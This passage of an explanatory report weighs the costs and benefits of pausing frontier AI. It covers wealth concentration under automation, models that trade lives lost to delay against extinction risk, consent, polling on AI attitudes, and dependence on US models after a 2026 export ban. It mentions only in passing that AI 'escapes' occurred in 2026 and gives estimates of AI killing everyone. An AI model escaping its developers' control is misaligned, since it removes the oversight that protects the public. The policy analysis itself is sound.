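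But Trammell doubts this will happen. AI will probably invent new things to buy, and the rich may want unlimited amounts of some of them, such as extra years of life. Human services also take up time, so people may skip a live concert, even a free one, if machines offer something much better. The arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of American output, and the sector's wages make up less than 0.6%.

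Computing could become cheaper or more expensive. In Patel's interview, the speakers noted that the share of income spent on computing had been falling even as the number of transistors in the world grew enormously. But Patel added that renting an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, cost more in June 2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips had since appeared. For now, people are finding new uses for AI computing faster than manufacturers can supply it.

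Firms also have a legal reason to keep employing people. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* argues that a person will always have to take responsibility for an AI's decisions, since a court cannot punish a machine. This would preserve some well-paid jobs, but a firm may need only one responsible manager where it used to need a department.

### Who owns the capital

If most income came from capital, income inequality would come to resemble wealth inequality, which is much greater. Economists often measure both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in listed companies, it is above 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

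The kind of capital people own also matters. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated factory. The fastest growth may come from young private companies that small investors cannot buy into. Anthropic, for example, was valued at hundreds of billions of dollars while still private. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

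Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to keep widening after full automation, because richer people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or to those of their heirs who saved most. They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. They think such a tax would in some ways be easier to justify than taxes are now, since the state would no longer need to reward hard work. But it would be harder to collect, because investors could shift their wealth abroad faster. An investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country would need roughly a decade to have twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax if capital earns 5% a year, but less than a year if it earns 100%.

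Poor countries would have the most trouble, because cheap labour has attracted investment to them. Trammell and Patel expect that, with full automation, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Imas also thinks his more hopeful account applies less well to developing countries that make commodities for rich ones. A tax that shared American profits among Americans would not narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and Mechanize's promises are strongest for citizens of rich democracies. Abundance could therefore reduce poverty in rich countries while widening that gap.

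### What calibrated models find

Before full automation, AI could reduce wage inequality but increase wealth inequality. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, use data on 28,588 British workers. About 60% of workers near the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% near the 10th percentile. But high earners own the most assets, so they gain most if AI raises the return on capital.

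Rockall and colleagues put both effects into a model of the British economy from 2014 to 2048. In the main version, AI has the same total effect on the capital share as earlier automation did. In an extended version, firms choose how much AI to adopt, and they adopt more because replacing highly paid people saves more money. The table gives Gini coefficients on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Earlier automation | AI, main version | AI, extended version |
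|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the wage Gini | +2.05 | −1.73 | −3.91 |
| Change in the wealth Gini | +6.89 | +7.18 | +13.67 |
| Change in output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |

Average wages hardly change in any of these cases, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Wages become more equal mainly because AI replaces some of the work of high earners. Rockall and colleagues also consider it likely that AI will instead make high earners more productive. In that case, the wage Gini falls by only 0.22 points, while wealth inequality rises about as much as before. The model leaves out new kinds of jobs, which could help workers.

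It also finds that, in the extended version, a 15% tax on capital lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points, about a quarter of the increase that AI causes. But the tax reduces output by 26.9%, more than the whole gain from AI, and average wages by 11.8%, partly because firms adopt less AI. This counts against the claim that redistribution would be cheap, although losses this large depend on the details of the model, and governments could choose taxes that discourage investment less. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances, since people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they can spend themselves.

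Studies of individual occupations look more hopeful. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* describes research on lawyers, consultants and customer-service agents in which AI helped the least skilled or experienced workers most. But GovAI warns that AI could still favour highly paid occupations over others, which studies of a single occupation cannot detect. In the June interview, Imas said a recent comparison of economists' labour-market forecasts found disagreement in every direction. He blamed a lack of data, especially on how much more people buy when AI makes something cheaper.

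### Income without influence

A generous payment can raise a person's income without giving them any say over the economy that funds it. This is L Rudolf L's main concern in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). He argues that AI that replaces labour gives governments and companies less reason to care about people, and makes those who already have power more effective and harder to displace. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that includes a revised version of the argument, adds that money would buy results more directly, because its owner would no longer need to find people and persuade them to do the work.

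Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is worth little to employers, above all the elderly. But many of the elderly once worked, and nearly all have working relatives who vote. It is uncertain whether this support would survive if hardly anyone worked.

Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives citizens cash payments, which a later government could stop. A public wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so it can collect dividends even from companies that move abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens their own shares, with voting rights. Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen a switch that could shut down a piece of valuable equipment, as a substitute for the power to strike, though this would be dangerous if badly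 designed. They don't recommend any one scheme, but schemes that pay the same amount can differ greatly in how long the payments are likely to last.

### Whether delay changes the outcome or only its date

In Restrepo's model, a delay could change how the economy adjusts but not where it ends up. The final wage depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero whenever computing keeps growing. Wages adjust gradually if computing power is the main constraint. But if computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each advance can suddenly cut wages in one occupation while another still earns a premium. A training ban that let chip production continue could therefore make the eventual transition more abrupt.

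Korinek and Suh find larger benefits from going slowly. In their AGI scenarios, slower automation could raise wages substantially, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output. Wages also might not collapse if AI automated many tasks in a burst but left others to people, because investment could keep up. But these gains come from slower automation over many years, and a short pause followed by equally rapid automation would mostly postpone the collapse in wages.

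Delay could change the final distribution if, as Trammell and Patel argue, ownership at the time of the transition determines who is rich afterwards. Workers would have more years to save from their wages, but the rich would also go on saving, probably faster. Suppose the richest tenth own 70% of all capital, and their wealth grows by 6% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. After a two-year delay, they would own 70.4%. If the government moved 1% of all capital each year from them to the 42% of people without shares, the richest tenth would instead own about 68%. The people who received the capital would own 2% of the total. In the earlier example, with capital income of 240, that would pay each of them only about 4% of the average income.

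A two-year delay is too short for ordinary saving or a small programme to change much. A government willing to transfer a large part of the nation's capital would not need a delay to do so. Acting before the transition still has an advantage, because capital may later be more mobile and its owners more powerful.

Lasting limits on how firms use AI could have more effect on the final distribution. Korinek and Suh consider a society that reserves certain jobs, such as judge and priest, for people even after machines can do them. With enough such jobs, wages keep rising under full automation. Customers and taxpayers would pay more for these services, and lawmakers would have to keep the restrictions permanently, whether or not they had slowed AI development.

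## Who bears the cost of waiting and who bears the risk of haste

A two-year delay may hardly change who ends up owning the wealth from AI, but some people would die before its benefits arrived. Others might survive because developers had more time to make AI safe. The two groups differ in age, health and nationality, so even people who agree about the risks can disagree about the best speed.

### Lives lost by waiting

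Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Mechanize's *Life after work*, argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by postponing medical progress. He compares a government that blocks AI companies to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. On this view, a delay is hardest on old, ill or poor people, who are least able to wait.

About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion alive. If advanced AI could prevent every death, a one-year delay would cost 60 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost 8.2 billion. The delay therefore saves more lives than it costs only if it lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by more than

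60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

The break-even figure rises with the length of the delay and falls if AI would prevent fewer deaths.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Break-even for a one-year delay | Break-even for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 points | 1.46 points |
| Half | 0.37 points | 0.73 points |
| A tenth | 0.07 points | 0.15 points |

Whether a pause could achieve this depends on how large the risk is to begin with. Dacombe (2026) reports in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans at 10%. If he is right, a year's delay would break even if it removed about a fourteenth of the risk, or less than a hundredth if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite a forecasting tournament in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*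 that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. At that level, the delay would have to remove about a quarter of the risk, or a fortieth if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths.

Delaying AI-developed treatments would mostly harm people who would die around the time the treatments were due, rather than people who are dying now. Suppose AI would produce effective treatments in 2036, and a one-year pause moves them to 2037. People whom the treatments would have saved in 2036 would die, but the pause would make no difference to someone who dies in 2027. A patient with months to live has a large stake in a pause only if new AI would produce cures almost immediately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who makes the most detailed case against long delays, doubts that it would. He points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that new medicines need clinical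 trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

Poor people may wait longer than rich people for new treatments. Effective combination treatment for HIV reached rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 2% of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed it were getting it. Lawmakers who wanted to save lives in poor countries could do a good deal by distributing existing medicines faster, whether or not they paused AI development.

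### What counting lives leaves out

The calculation treats the death of a 90-year-old and the death of a child as equal losses. Counting years of life instead lowers the break-even figure for a one-year delay from 0.73 to 0.18 points, if the people who die in a given year would otherwise have lived another 10 years and the average person alive has 40 years left. But if AI also restored the old to youthful health, everyone it saved could expect the same long life, and the figure would return to 0.73.

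It also leaves out people not yet born. Counting ten future people for every person alive would lower the figure to about 0.07 points. Barnett rejects this kind of reasoning because the number of possible future people is so large that the living would hardly matter. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper reaches a different result largely because it considers only people who already exist, leaving future generations for later work.

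Illness, poverty and disasters that kill only some people are also left out. Counting illness and poverty would increase the estimated harm from waiting, while counting smaller disasters would increase the estimated benefit if the extra time also helped to prevent them.

### When Bostrom would launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence is built and doesn't kill everyone, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be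 33%.

An average can rise even when nearly everyone expects to die. At a risk of 96%, the average is 56 years, but only because a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years outweighs a 96% chance of immediate death. Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom does not recommend it. His later models ask how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

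where p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today and r is the rate at which safety research shrinks it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

If the risk from launching superintelligence falls by 10% each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the best wait at about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. At a starting risk of 5%, there is no reason to wait. If people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, the eight-month delay grows to 2.6 years and the 9.4-year delay to 11.3 years. Very slow safety research favours an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

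These figures are for an average person. Changing m₀ in the formula gives the best wait for people with more or less time left, still assuming the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Years a person has left without superintelligence | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4 months |
| 20 | None | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 4 years | 12.7 years |

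An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old could agree on every fact about AI and still want superintelligence launched at dates more than a decade apart. Bostrom also argues that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should prefer an earlier date. He rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at 70 and extra years add little, which would favour the young and a longer wait. In his view, people probably expect little of old age because of its illnesses, which superintelligence might cure.

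His conclusions depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. He acknowledges that a breakthrough against ageing that didn't require superintelligence could justify waiting much longer, but he does not estimate how likely that is. Large gains for the poor also depend on whether anyone shares the benefits with them, and he leaves most questions of distribution aside.

Even Bostrom's own assumptions support a pause in some cases. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the system quickly, then hold it back for a few months or years before full deployment. That is closer to a rule on release than to a halt in training, and it would do little to slow the race to build the system.

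### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's model is mainly about length of life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much danger people should accept to become richer. A planner runs AI that raises consumption but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and can stop at any time. The planner should keep going while

g/δ > v(c),

where g is the yearly growth in consumption, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them than another increase in spending, so v(c) rises and eventually the planner stops.

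With growth of 10% a year, a 1% yearly risk of extinction and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the planner's choice depends a great deal on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption ends up 55 times as high, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner never starts in either case. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises sharply if AI also reduces mortality, because longer lives keep their value as people grow richer.

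The model can also be applied to rich and poor people separately. In the first version, with a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes a tenth as much values a year of life at only 3.7 years of her consumption. She would want the AI to run for 63 years, accepting a 47% risk of extinction over that time. This supports the claim that the poor have most to gain from haste, but only if their consumption also grows by 10% a year. If it grew by only 3%, she would not want the AI to run at all.

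### Risks that other people choose

A surgical patient can refuse the operation, but a company that builds a dangerous AI system exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to, while its owners receive much of the profit. Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Anthropic's 14-day wait, is 58. He writes in *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else over whether Häggström lives to 65.

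Experts see a similar division between those who create the risks and those who face them. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers would cause a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

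Developers face the danger too, but that may not make them careful enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests that people who value only their own survival would rationally accept bigger risks than humanity as a whole should, because they ignore everyone who might live later. A chief executive's willingness to share the danger is therefore weak evidence that others should accept it.

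Compensation could in principle replace consent, but the sums would be enormous. Suppose a lab's early launch adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. The expected loss is 8.2 million lives. At $1 million per life, the lab would owe $8.2 trillion, nearly six times the valuation Anthropic sought when it listed its shares. Nobody could collect damages after extinction, so the lab would have to pay in advance, for example through a tax or by giving shares to the public.

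A pause also has a consent problem, because people who die waiting for a cure have not agreed to wait. Some defenders of a pause reply that failing to save someone is less serious than killing them, and that the disease is responsible for the death, not the lawmakers. Barnett's surgeon example counters this, since lawmakers who forbid research actively stop other people from helping. The break-even figure depends on this disagreement. For someone who thinks causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only 0.37 points instead of 0.73.

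### Who wants to go slower

Neither a pause nor a race can have everyone's consent, but in two 2025 polls most Americans preferred caution to speed. In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% put speed first. In the Axios Harris Poll that May, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later. About nine in ten baby boomers agreed, the most of any generation.

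Bostrom's model implies the opposite for older people. They may think the risk is higher than he does or doubt that AI will cure ageing, and many care about grandchildren who have more years to lose. Bostrom warns that, for reasons like these, people's stated preferences may not match their narrow self-interest.

Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries, though not simply by wealth. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea. A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced ones. But within countries, people with higher incomes trusted AI more.

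People in poorer countries are thus more favourable to AI than people in richer ones, which fits the case for haste, but within a country poorer people are less favourable than richer people. Concern and trust are only rough guides to whether someone wants a slowdown, and these surveys all predate the escapes, warnings and petitions of 2026.

### Countries that depend on someone else's models

For most countries, how fast frontier AI advances matters less than whether they can use what the leading labs build. On June 12, 2026, the US government cut that access without slowing development, barring everyone who was not an American national from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) says the ban included foreign employees of American companies and allied countries' cyber defenders.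 Anthropic took both models offline for all users to make sure it complied. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The government partly relaxed the order after two weeks and lifted it within three.

Britain, a close US ally, sought an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban, but Washington told British officials there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On July 7 a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose AI and other technologies "at a whim", as reported in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). The committee also found that the government had no coherent strategy for its technology partnerships. Owning data centres does not guarantee access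 to the models that run in them, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. In October the Council for Science and Technology, an official advisory body, warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer", as Daws (2026) reports in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*.

Britain's difficulties continued after the ban ended. In September, Dacombe relayed a report that Anthropic had not offered Britain's AI Security Institute access to its latest model, Mythos 5.1. Safety cooperation between governments therefore also depends on goodwill, and that dependence would weaken any international pause that relied on shared testing.

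Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI. Most poorer countries have far less to spend than Britain and were further from the frontier before the ban. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had gone to 200 institutions in just 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

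A worldwide cap on capability would help these countries more than a rule that slowed every developer equally. Once open-weight developers had caught up, any country with suitable chips could run their models without US permission. But running even a free model requires chips, electricity and engineers, so countries without them would depend on a cloud provider instead of a lab.

A delay could also give poorer countries more time to grow before AI makes their cheap labour less valuable. Suppose a poor country's income per person is 10% of a rich country's and grows by 5% a year, while the rich country's grows by 2%. After two years, the poor country's income per person would be 10.6% of the rich country's. This extra growth matters if Trammell and Patel are right that full automation would preserve differences in capital between countries, but the gap preserved after a two-year delay would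 be nearly as large as today's. The poor country would also go without any improvements that better AI might have made to its schools and clinics during the delay.

Governments of follower countries may not want this time. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called pausing AI a "double betrayal", according to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*. She argued that countries that harness AI would lead in medicine and business and have far more powerful militaries. A country that paused alone would give up these advantages without slowing anyone else.

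An international ban on large training runs would avoid that problem but would create a different divide between countries. The United States would keep its trained models and chips, and countries with no frontier lab could not legally build one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and promises the others access to civilian nuclear technology in return for not building weapons. An AI treaty could likewise guarantee access to existing models, but after June 2026 other governments would want a guarantee that Washington could not withdraw by letter.
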